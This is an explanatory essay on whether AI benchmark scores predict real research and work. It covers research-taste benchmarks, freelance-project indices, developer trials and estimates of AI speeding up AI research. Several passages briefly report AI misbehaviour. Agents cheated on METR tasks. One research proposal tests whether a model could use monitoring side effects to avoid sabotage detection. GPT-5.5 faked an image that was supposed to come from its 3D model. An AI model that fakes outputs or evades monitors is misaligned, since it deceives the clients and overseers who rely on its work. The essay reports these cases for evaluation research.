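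Long time horizons don't seem to guarantee success on open research questions. R&D World reports that METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. METR (2026) cautioned that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. If the estimate is taken at face value, Sol would complete more than half of METR's eight-hour tasks, yet with 3,000 GPU-hours it achieved 15% of the gain from one human idea. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, so agents can sometimes produce ideas that people have missed, but a proof can be checked line by line. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to judge for themselves whether a failed experiment had ruled out an idea, and they usually decided too soon.

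## How well people and models judge research ideas

The agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments but were bad at deciding which ideas were worth testing. Those decisions depend on research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. An eight-hour task gives a candidate little chance to show taste, so several groups have tried to test it separately, usually by asking people or AI models to choose between research ideas.

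### Choosing a problem and choosing the next step

Research taste has two parts. The first is problem selection, or choosing which question to work on. The second is deciding how to proceed once the work has begun, including which experiment to run first, which measure to trust, and whether a failed test rules out an idea. Some researchers call these strategic and tactical taste. People gave the agents in the shadow evaluations their questions, so the agents' bad choices were all of the second kind.

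Both parts are hard to score because the results of a choice may take years to arrive and most rejected ideas are never tried. Suppose a laboratory considers ten proposals and carries out two, one of which succeeds. It chose well if only one of the other eight would have worked, and badly if seven would have, but it has no way to find out which is true.

Even when a project goes ahead, its result can be a misleading measure of the idea. A good idea may fail because somebody implemented it badly, as probably happened when Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO. A risky idea that failed may still have been a good bet, since the rewards for risky problems in science can be large. Evaluators who don't want to wait for results usually ask experts which ideas are better and treat their answers as correct.

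### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August, measures how often AI models prefer the same proposals as experienced AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues first gave it 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which small teams spend four months on a project. They asked it what questions might have led to those proposals, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 in total. The model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and an AI grader cut these to 20 per question. With some human guidance, an AI agent then picked three of each 20, favouring those that resembled the human proposals. After some polishing, the final set had 135 proposals of fewer than 300 words each.

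One of them concerns software that monitors an AI model for sabotage. The model might notice side effects of the monitoring, such as delays, and the project would test whether noticing them helps it avoid detection. The project would compare a model that knows only the monitoring rules with one that has also seen records of its earlier sessions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated the proposals. Four of them rated the three proposals for each question. Working alone, they first scored each proposal from 1 (typical AI output) to 5 (comparable to a full-time researcher's proposal) and said how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

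They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. If they shared the work equally, each of them spent about nine hours, or roughly a day's work, on the judgments behind this test of taste. New members of Alon's laboratory, by contrast, spend three months choosing a problem.

When working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, little more than chance. Overall, agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49%. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the two researchers who had held a separate discussion, so partners who talked each other into the same mistake would not have raised the figure. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that the conversation was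 useful. The samples were small, and the 68% comes from about 60 comparisons.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues paired up proposals that the same researcher had scored. They kept a pair if the researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Of these, 74 compare proposals for different questions and 18 compare proposals for the same question.

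Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. For each proposal in a pair, this estimate uses a score from someone who had not discussed the proposal with the researcher who set the answer. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate depends on which pairs the limit removed, and removing pairs at random gave estimates from 70% to 82%. It covers only pairs that somebody found easy to separate, so for an ordinary pair, 53% is a better guide to how often two researchers working alone would agree.

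### What 60% means on 92 pairs

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

With so few pairs, luck has a large effect on these scores. If a model has a probability *p* of choosing correctly on each of *n* independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

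Fable 5's accuracy of 60% on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%. Fable 5 might therefore be no better than chance, or nearly as good as the researchers. Reducing the margin of error from 10 points to 3 would take about 1,000 pairs.

The figures in the table are calculated with the same formula on different parts of the benchmark. Baig and colleagues tested each model with and without the question each proposal was meant to answer, and the 60% figure combines the results of both tests.

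| Pairs | Fable 5 | Margin of error | Agreement among researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 60% | ±10 points | 77% |
| 74 from different questions, questions shown | 69% | ±11 points | 76% |
| 74 from different questions, questions hidden | 61% | ±11 points | 76% |
| 18 from the same question, question shown | 31% | ±21 points | 82% |
| 18 from the same question, question hidden | 47% | ±23 points | 82% |
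| 52 without the four most common proposals | 62% | ±13 points | about 70% |

The researchers' 77% is uncertain too. They scored 17 points higher than Fable 5, and combining the errors in the two scores gives a margin of about 13 points on that gap. People were probably better on these pairs, but their lead could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The true margins are wider because the pairs are not independent. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get ten pairs wrong at once. Without those four, the gap falls to 8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

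The benchmark can't rank the models, because the standard deviation of their 19 scores was 5.1 points and random guessing would have produced about 5.2. Small changes in wording also affected the scores. The main test asked models to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own preference instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%.

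Two other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. It also scored 69% on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. If the pairs were independent, random guessing would score at least that high less than once in 1,000 tries. But 69% is the best result from several ways of dividing the data, and the score fell to 61% when the questions were hidden.

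The two kinds of pair roughly match the two parts of taste. Choosing between proposals for different questions partly means choosing a problem, while proposals for the same question differ mainly in how to tackle it. Fable 5 seems better at judging proposals for different questions, although 18 pairs are too few to say much about proposals for the same question.

### Why the models disagreed with the researchers

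Same-question pairs were difficult partly because models favored the proposal that answered the question more directly. Both researchers and models had instructions to judge the proposals on their merits instead. An AI classifier found that 42% of the models' explanations for same-question pairs were based mainly on how well a proposal answered the question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

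This is a plausible weakness in a system trained to follow instructions. In research, the question somebody asks is often not quite the right one, and a good proposal may have to change it. But removing the question doesn't fully solve the problem, since Fable 5 still got only 47% of these pairs right without it.

The order of the two proposals also affected the models' judgments. Swapping them changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, and the models most affected tended to score lower.

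Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare the proposals on importance, tractability (how likely a small team is to finish the project) and novelty. The models' overall preferences correlated with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgments had little relation to the researchers' preferences. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51), although novelty had almost no effect on most of the models' own choices.

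Showing a model examples of the researchers' past ratings did not reliably correct this. It raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they were often learning which techniques a particular researcher liked, which could raise a model's score without making it better at judging research.

### Asking models for ideas

Researchers also have to come up with ideas worth judging. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in a selection meeting for the Fellows Program. They had chosen the two from 40 and edited them lightly. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. An average ranking against professional researchers is respectable, but people had done some of the selection, and two proposals are too few to support a general conclusion.

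METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a harder version of this exercise, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff did not consider any of them useful. Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar".

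These statements are compatible if the bar is lower than METR's standard for an evaluation it would run. A design might contain a promising idea and still need too much work to be worth adopting. If so, models have improved considerably in a year but have not yet produced anything METR wants. The update includes only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

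This task has one advantage over TASTE because the judges are also the intended users of the evaluations. When METR's staff say they wouldn't use an evaluation, they are reporting a decision about their own work as well as an opinion of the evaluation's quality. They could still be wrong, since a design that looks unpromising on paper might have worked if somebody had built it.

In another task in the update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably resembles Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of arguments with expert ratings that METR (2026) used when it evaluated Opus 5.5 in September. Judging such arguments matters for research because a plan can rest on a bad argument that no quick experiment would expose. But a model that rates arguments well might still choose poor experiments.

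There is less evidence on how well models choose the next step. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR did not score these choices, but the pattern resembles that in the shadow evaluations.

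### Checking ideas against results

Instead of asking experts, researchers can compare a model's choices with what later happened to each idea. Citations are the easiest measure because anyone can count them. A small trial in 2025 took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning and ranked them by citation velocity (citations per month over their first 15 months). AI models then saw short descriptions of the papers' methods, without the results, and chose the better idea from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were all about equally bad at predicting the ranking, and longer descriptions didn't help much.

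This is weak evidence that the models lacked taste. Citations depend on luck, fashion and the authors' fame as well as the idea, so even a perfect judge of ideas could not predict them closely. The trial also excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, which removed most of the bad ideas that a judge with good taste would have avoided.

Experimental results are a more direct measure. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked human experts and language models which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On pairs about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on thousands of earlier pairs, and that could search the literature, was right 64.4% of the time. On the full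 test set it was right 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than chance.

The experts did surprisingly poorly, which suggests that confidence in one's taste may not be justified. But the question was narrow, because both methods in a pair had been good enough to publish, and a researcher with good taste might mostly be good at avoiding ideas that never get that far. The method with the higher benchmark score may also be the less interesting one. The trained model learned something closer to choosing the next step than to choosing a problem, because somebody had already decided that the benchmarks were worth improving on.

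The most laborious way to judge research ideas is to carry them out. In 2024, Si and colleagues asked more than 100 language-processing researchers to write or review research ideas, and the reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out one of the human or AI ideas, assigned at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

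The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which erased the AI ideas' initial lead and put the human ideas ahead on several measures. So reviewers who saw only a description had overrated the AI ideas, perhaps because language models are good at making a plan sound new. TASTE's raters may have overrated some proposals for the same reason, since AI wrote all the descriptions and the raters had six minutes for each. However, the models that generated the ideas in 2024 are now very old, and the size of the drop may be different today.

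### Good taste or shared opinion

The experts in TASTE disagreed a lot, and this may not be only because there were just ten people spending a few minutes on each proposal. Experts also disagree about finished papers. When NeurIPS compared two committees' decisions on the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees differed on about a quarter of them each time.

To compare these figures with TASTE, we can convert them to the rate at which two committees would put a random pair of papers in the same order. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions and half the papers one accepts are also accepted by the other, their underlying scores correlate at about 0.53, assuming a bivariate normal distribution. The arcsine formula used for hiring then gives a rate of about 68%. Each committee had several reviewers and could read the results, while TASTE's raters had only short plans,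 so it isn't surprising that individual raters agreed less often.

Agreement is useful evidence of good taste only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

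An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark, because 13% of the benchmark's answers would be wrong. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, for example that a certain technique will never work, they can agree 77% of the time and be right much less often. A model that learned to match them would learn the same mistake.

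The recorded discussions contain some evidence for each view. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In about a third, somebody had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or both researchers had found the text confusing. Clearing up such errors should make people's judgements more accurate as well as more alike. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Those disagreements may have no correct answer. Alon similarly thinks two good scientists can reasonably want to work on different problems.

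The researchers also came from two organisations in the same small field, and one researcher determined about 40% of the benchmark's answers. A model might therefore score highly by learning the preferences of one community, or even of one person. Such a model would still be useful to a laboratory that wanted a quick substitute for its own researchers' opinions, but much less useful for finding a good idea that the whole community had overlooked.

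In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, also compared reviewers' scores with papers' later citations. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but some among rejected ones. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at telling which of the good ones would matter. Range restriction and luck would both hide some of their skill, but the result is a reason not to treat a reviewer's preference between two good proposals as the truth about which is better.

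Checking whether the answers in TASTE are right would require carrying out the proposals, including the ones the researchers disliked. At the Fellows Program's standard of two people for four months per proposal, the benchmark's 50 proposals would take about 33 person-years. AI agents could do the work faster, but they still abandon good ideas after one weak test, so their failures would be little evidence that a proposal was bad.

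## How AI task scores compare with results in real work

Nobody has carried out all the research proposals that experts and models have ranked, so it's hard to say whose judgment was right. Other kinds of work produce results sooner. A client can accept or reject a finished design, and a developer can time a repair. These results could be compared with an AI agent's task scores, just as a supervisor's ratings can be compared with a mechanic's test scores.

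### What could serve as the criterion

The most direct way to evaluate an agent is to ask whether a client or employer would accept its work. Another is to measure how much time it saves its users, though this can be misleading. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The two differ when AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, gives the example of colleagues at METR who generate a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Making such a diagram 20 times as fast as before adds very little value.

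Discoveries are the natural criterion for research. In work for METR in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery. But these records cover whole fields and don't show which agent contributed what, so they can't be matched with agents' scores the way ratings can be matched with mechanics' scores.

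No one seems to have published a validity coefficient for a task-length benchmark. Evaluators have published separate comparisons, but most of them show how well a few agents did at real work without showing whether agents with higher benchmark scores did better.

### Messy tasks and human judges

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which tend to involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite, and METR later found that their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

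For example, an agent might add a feature to a program and pass every test, but leave the feature undocumented and duplicate existing code. An automatic test would count this as a success, but the program's maintainers might send it back. The agent has done most of the work, so its output may still be useful to someone willing to fix it, but it is less finished than readers might expect from the benchmark score.

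Agents are also getting better at messy work. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, Tom's Hardware reports. These are all coding tasks, but the result suggests that poor specification is a smaller obstacle than it was.

According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

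In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons he estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

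This gap is evidence against reading benchmark horizons literally, but the 33-fold ratio makes it look bigger than it is. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 0.60. A curve with that slope and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has a 50% horizon of about two hours and predicts 44% success on three-hour tasks, close to the 46% that OpenAI reported. On a task where the benchmark-based curve predicts 80% success, the internal curve predicts about 33%, a difference an employer would notice.

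Part of the gap may also come from whose time the evaluators measured. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on how long its own researchers take, a difference of that size would account for much of the 33-fold gap, even if agents did equally well on both kinds of work. Naam also lists the objection that some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. METR checks that a person can complete each of its tasks, but nobody can check everything researchers ask of an agent this way. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent with an 80% success rate would complete 94% of the possible ones.

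### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on work that people were paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, created it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

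The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index was released in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later rates of 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all by mid-2026. The index has 240 projects, so the 15.8% figure has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

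Some of the increase came from better conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a full set of professional software, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two new models, because it costs more to run. The comparison with 2025 is therefore between whole systems, not just models. This is reasonable from an employer's point of view, since an employer would also use the best available set-up.

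METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so its curve predicts about 50% success on an 11.5-hour task. On RLI, where the median project takes 11.5 hours, the same model succeeded 4% of the time. This doesn't show that METR's measurement was wrong, because RLI includes fields such as animation and architecture, and METR has never suggested that its horizons apply to them. But a reader who took "12 hours" to mean any 12 hours of work would greatly overestimate how often the model succeeds on RLI projects.

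Using a different number of hours would not fix the problem either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on RLI did not fall as the human time increased, and if anything rose slightly. Transcribing music is still too hard for the agents, though a skilled professional can do it quickly. Yet the agents can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Human time is a reasonable measure of difficulty within software, but it is a poor predictor of what an agent can do across a mixed set of jobs.

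The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until its average pass rate for four older agents matched the human rate, then tried it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom picture that was supposed to come from its 3D model. The judge would have had to open the 3D model and look at it to notice, and agents are still bad at that kind of computer work.

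Yet the judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even though its scores for the newer models were two or three times too high. The error grew when the models changed. An employer can use the same welding test for years because new applicants resemble old ones, but a new AI model may fail in ways that earlier models didn't. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a scoring method that worked for one generation will work for the next.

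### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI has come closest to testing agents as an employer would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents must find the relevant context and use the same tools as the staff, and graders hold them to the standards expected of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for an employee.

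An average of 65% may be further from that standard than it sounds, because an agent can earn marks for parts of a task without producing a usable result. If a report had to meet ten requirements and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. In practice, the requirements are related and some matter less than others, so the chance of a usable report would be higher. But a score that includes partial credit will often differ from the judgment of an employer who needs a finished report.

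Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI does better on benchmarks than in real work. Designers often choose tasks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare AI with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

### Developers with and without AI

METR's developer trials instead measured how long experienced programmers took to finish real work. In the first trial, in early 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took longer when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

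METR (2025) discussed how to reconcile this result with its own finding that AI agents could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. Both can be true because the benchmark measured agents working alone on self-contained tasks, while the trial measured people using AI on code they already knew well. These people probably also had higher standards for what they would accept.

The later trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR reports these changes in completion time when developers could use AI:

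| Group | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who took part again | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

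If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a study could underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four. The average saving is 38%, but if the developer holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps most, the average for the remaining seven is 20%. This is similar to range restriction in hiring, except that here the participants selected the tasks and knew which ones would change the result.

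### Faster progress at Anthropic

A company that develops AI might care more about how quickly its models improve than about how quickly its staff finish tasks. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the pace of model improvement at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 staff interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

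The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

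The choice of models also affects how the trend in AI progress looks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when the company introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models that METR added make a lasting change look more likely.

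Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, so the redactions are no reason to think it was hiding a different view. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, even with access to it.

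METR estimates, again subjectively, that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

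This assessment is stronger evidence about real research than any earlier benchmark, because it measures improvement in models, the goal of a laboratory like Anthropic. But METR measured that improvement mostly with benchmarks. If AI helps researchers find whatever raises scores on well-specified tasks, the index will show rapid progress whether or not the models get better at open-ended work.

### How AI can speed up research without running it

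Evidence that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic is compatible with the shadow evaluations, in which agents wrote poor papers. Anthropic still has human researchers, who can give agents the work that agents do well and make the other decisions themselves.

Suppose a research project takes a person 40 hours: 20 to write code, 10 to wait for experiments, and 10 to choose the question, interpret results and decide what to try next. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, it takes 2.5 hours and the project takes 22.5. The researcher now works about 1.8 times as fast, even though the agents don't help choose the question. However fast the coding becomes, the other steps still take 20 hours, so the project can't go more than twice as fast unless AI helps with those too.

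Faster coding also changes which projects are worth trying, whereas that example assumes that the researcher does the same project as before. According to Brinsa, one researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Somebody has to notice which of the new results matter, so a person with good taste can benefit more than an agent without it.

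Kwa used a standard economic model to allow for this. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and their output of code rises by a factor *M* while everything else stays the same, their research output rises by a factor of

*U* = *M*^β

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. With β at 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the useful increase is about 4.4 times and *U* is about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

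Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't create more of it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By this rule, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research about 1.8 times as fast overall, and they would need to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

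Cotra (2026) gives a much higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods speed up, progress in methods has to triple for overall progress to double. She then assumes that experiments and researchers' labour are equally important for finding new methods, so labour has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty at both steps, she estimates that labour has to speed up four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten because easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster.

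In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her estimate. This is weak support for her estimate, because the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. By Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold speed-up would make research nearly four times as fast, about twice what METR found. Either the staff were too optimistic, or limited computing power and a shortage of new ideas slow research more than the rule implies.

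The models give different estimates of how much faster the researchers have become, but none requires an agent to do research alone. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company's agents could do the work of a research intern. It defines that work as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

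### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics results are the best evidence that agents can do more than the work of an intern. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check.

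One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is about as hard as solving the problem exactly. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. The ResearchGym agents, by contrast, kept proposing variations on one method. The model that produced the proof was newer and stronger, but the difference also suggests that narrow ideas are not a permanent limitation of AI.

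A time horizon can't describe such results, because nobody had solved these problems and so no human completion times exist. A problem that experts have failed to solve for years is harder, in the usual sense, than any eight-hour task, yet the same kind of AI system can solve one and still fail at an afternoon's laboratory work. How much effort people have put into a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can solve it.

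People had nonetheless done a great deal before the model began, as they do for any bounded task. They had found questions worth answering and stated them precisely enough for a proof to settle them. For the Unique Games Conjecture, they had also worked out what would follow if it were true, which is why a proof mattered so much.

Unlike with METR's tasks, there was no guarantee that these problems could be solved. Taste and persistence are most valuable in human research on such problems, because a mathematician who picks the wrong one can lose years. OpenAI instead tried thousands of problems and kept the successes. At a 9% success rate, someone who could attempt only ten problems would expect to make progress on about one, so they would have much more reason to choose carefully than someone who could attempt 4,000.

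This approach depends on being able to check results easily, as a computer often can with a proof. In machine learning, each attempt might use thousands of GPU-hours, so trying everything would take far too much compute, and the agent would still have to judge which negative results to trust. A large number of attempts can therefore partly make up for weak problem selection when results are easy to check, but probably not otherwise.

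### Why a validity coefficient for AI is hard to get

Hiring studies measure how well a test ranks job applicants, with a correlation of 0.33 for work samples. Comparisons of AI agents rarely measure how well a benchmark ranks the agents, but they often show whether an agent is good enough, which hiring studies seldom do for people.

| | Hiring studies of work samples | Comparisons of AI agents with real work |
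|---|---|---|
| Candidates | About 380 workers in the seven studies that Schmitt and colleagues reviewed | Six models in Hong's test, eight agents in the Center for AI Safety's chart |
| Outcome | Supervisors' ratings, or output | Acceptance by a client or employer, time saved, or pace of progress |
| Usual result | A correlation | A success rate or a speed-up |
| Main source of error | Noisy ratings and missing applicants | Few models, which differ in age, tools and budget |

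Across all the models on RLI, benchmark scores would almost certainly correlate strongly with automation rates, because newer models do better on both. The invented figures below show why this correlation would mean little. In this example, two companies each release one model a year, and each model attempts 100 real projects.

| Model | Year | Benchmark score | Projects accepted | Score compared with the year's average | Projects compared with the year's average |
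|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 2 | −5 | −1 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 4 | +5 | +1 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 8 | −5 | +1 |
| D | 2024 | 40 | 6 | +5 | −1 |
| E | 2025 | 50 | 10 | −5 | −1 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 12 | +5 | +1 |
| G | 2026 | 70 | 16 | −5 | +1 |
| H | 2026 | 80 | 14 | +5 | −1 |

The calculation used for the five invented mechanics gives a correlation of 800/√(4,200 × 168), or 0.95, far higher than the validity of any hiring test.

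The last two columns remove the date trend by comparing each model only with the other one released that year. Their products are 5, 5, −5, −5, 5, 5, −5 and −5, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. The model with the higher score was better at real work in two of the four years and worse in the other two, so picking the higher-scoring model each year would have worked no better than picking at random.

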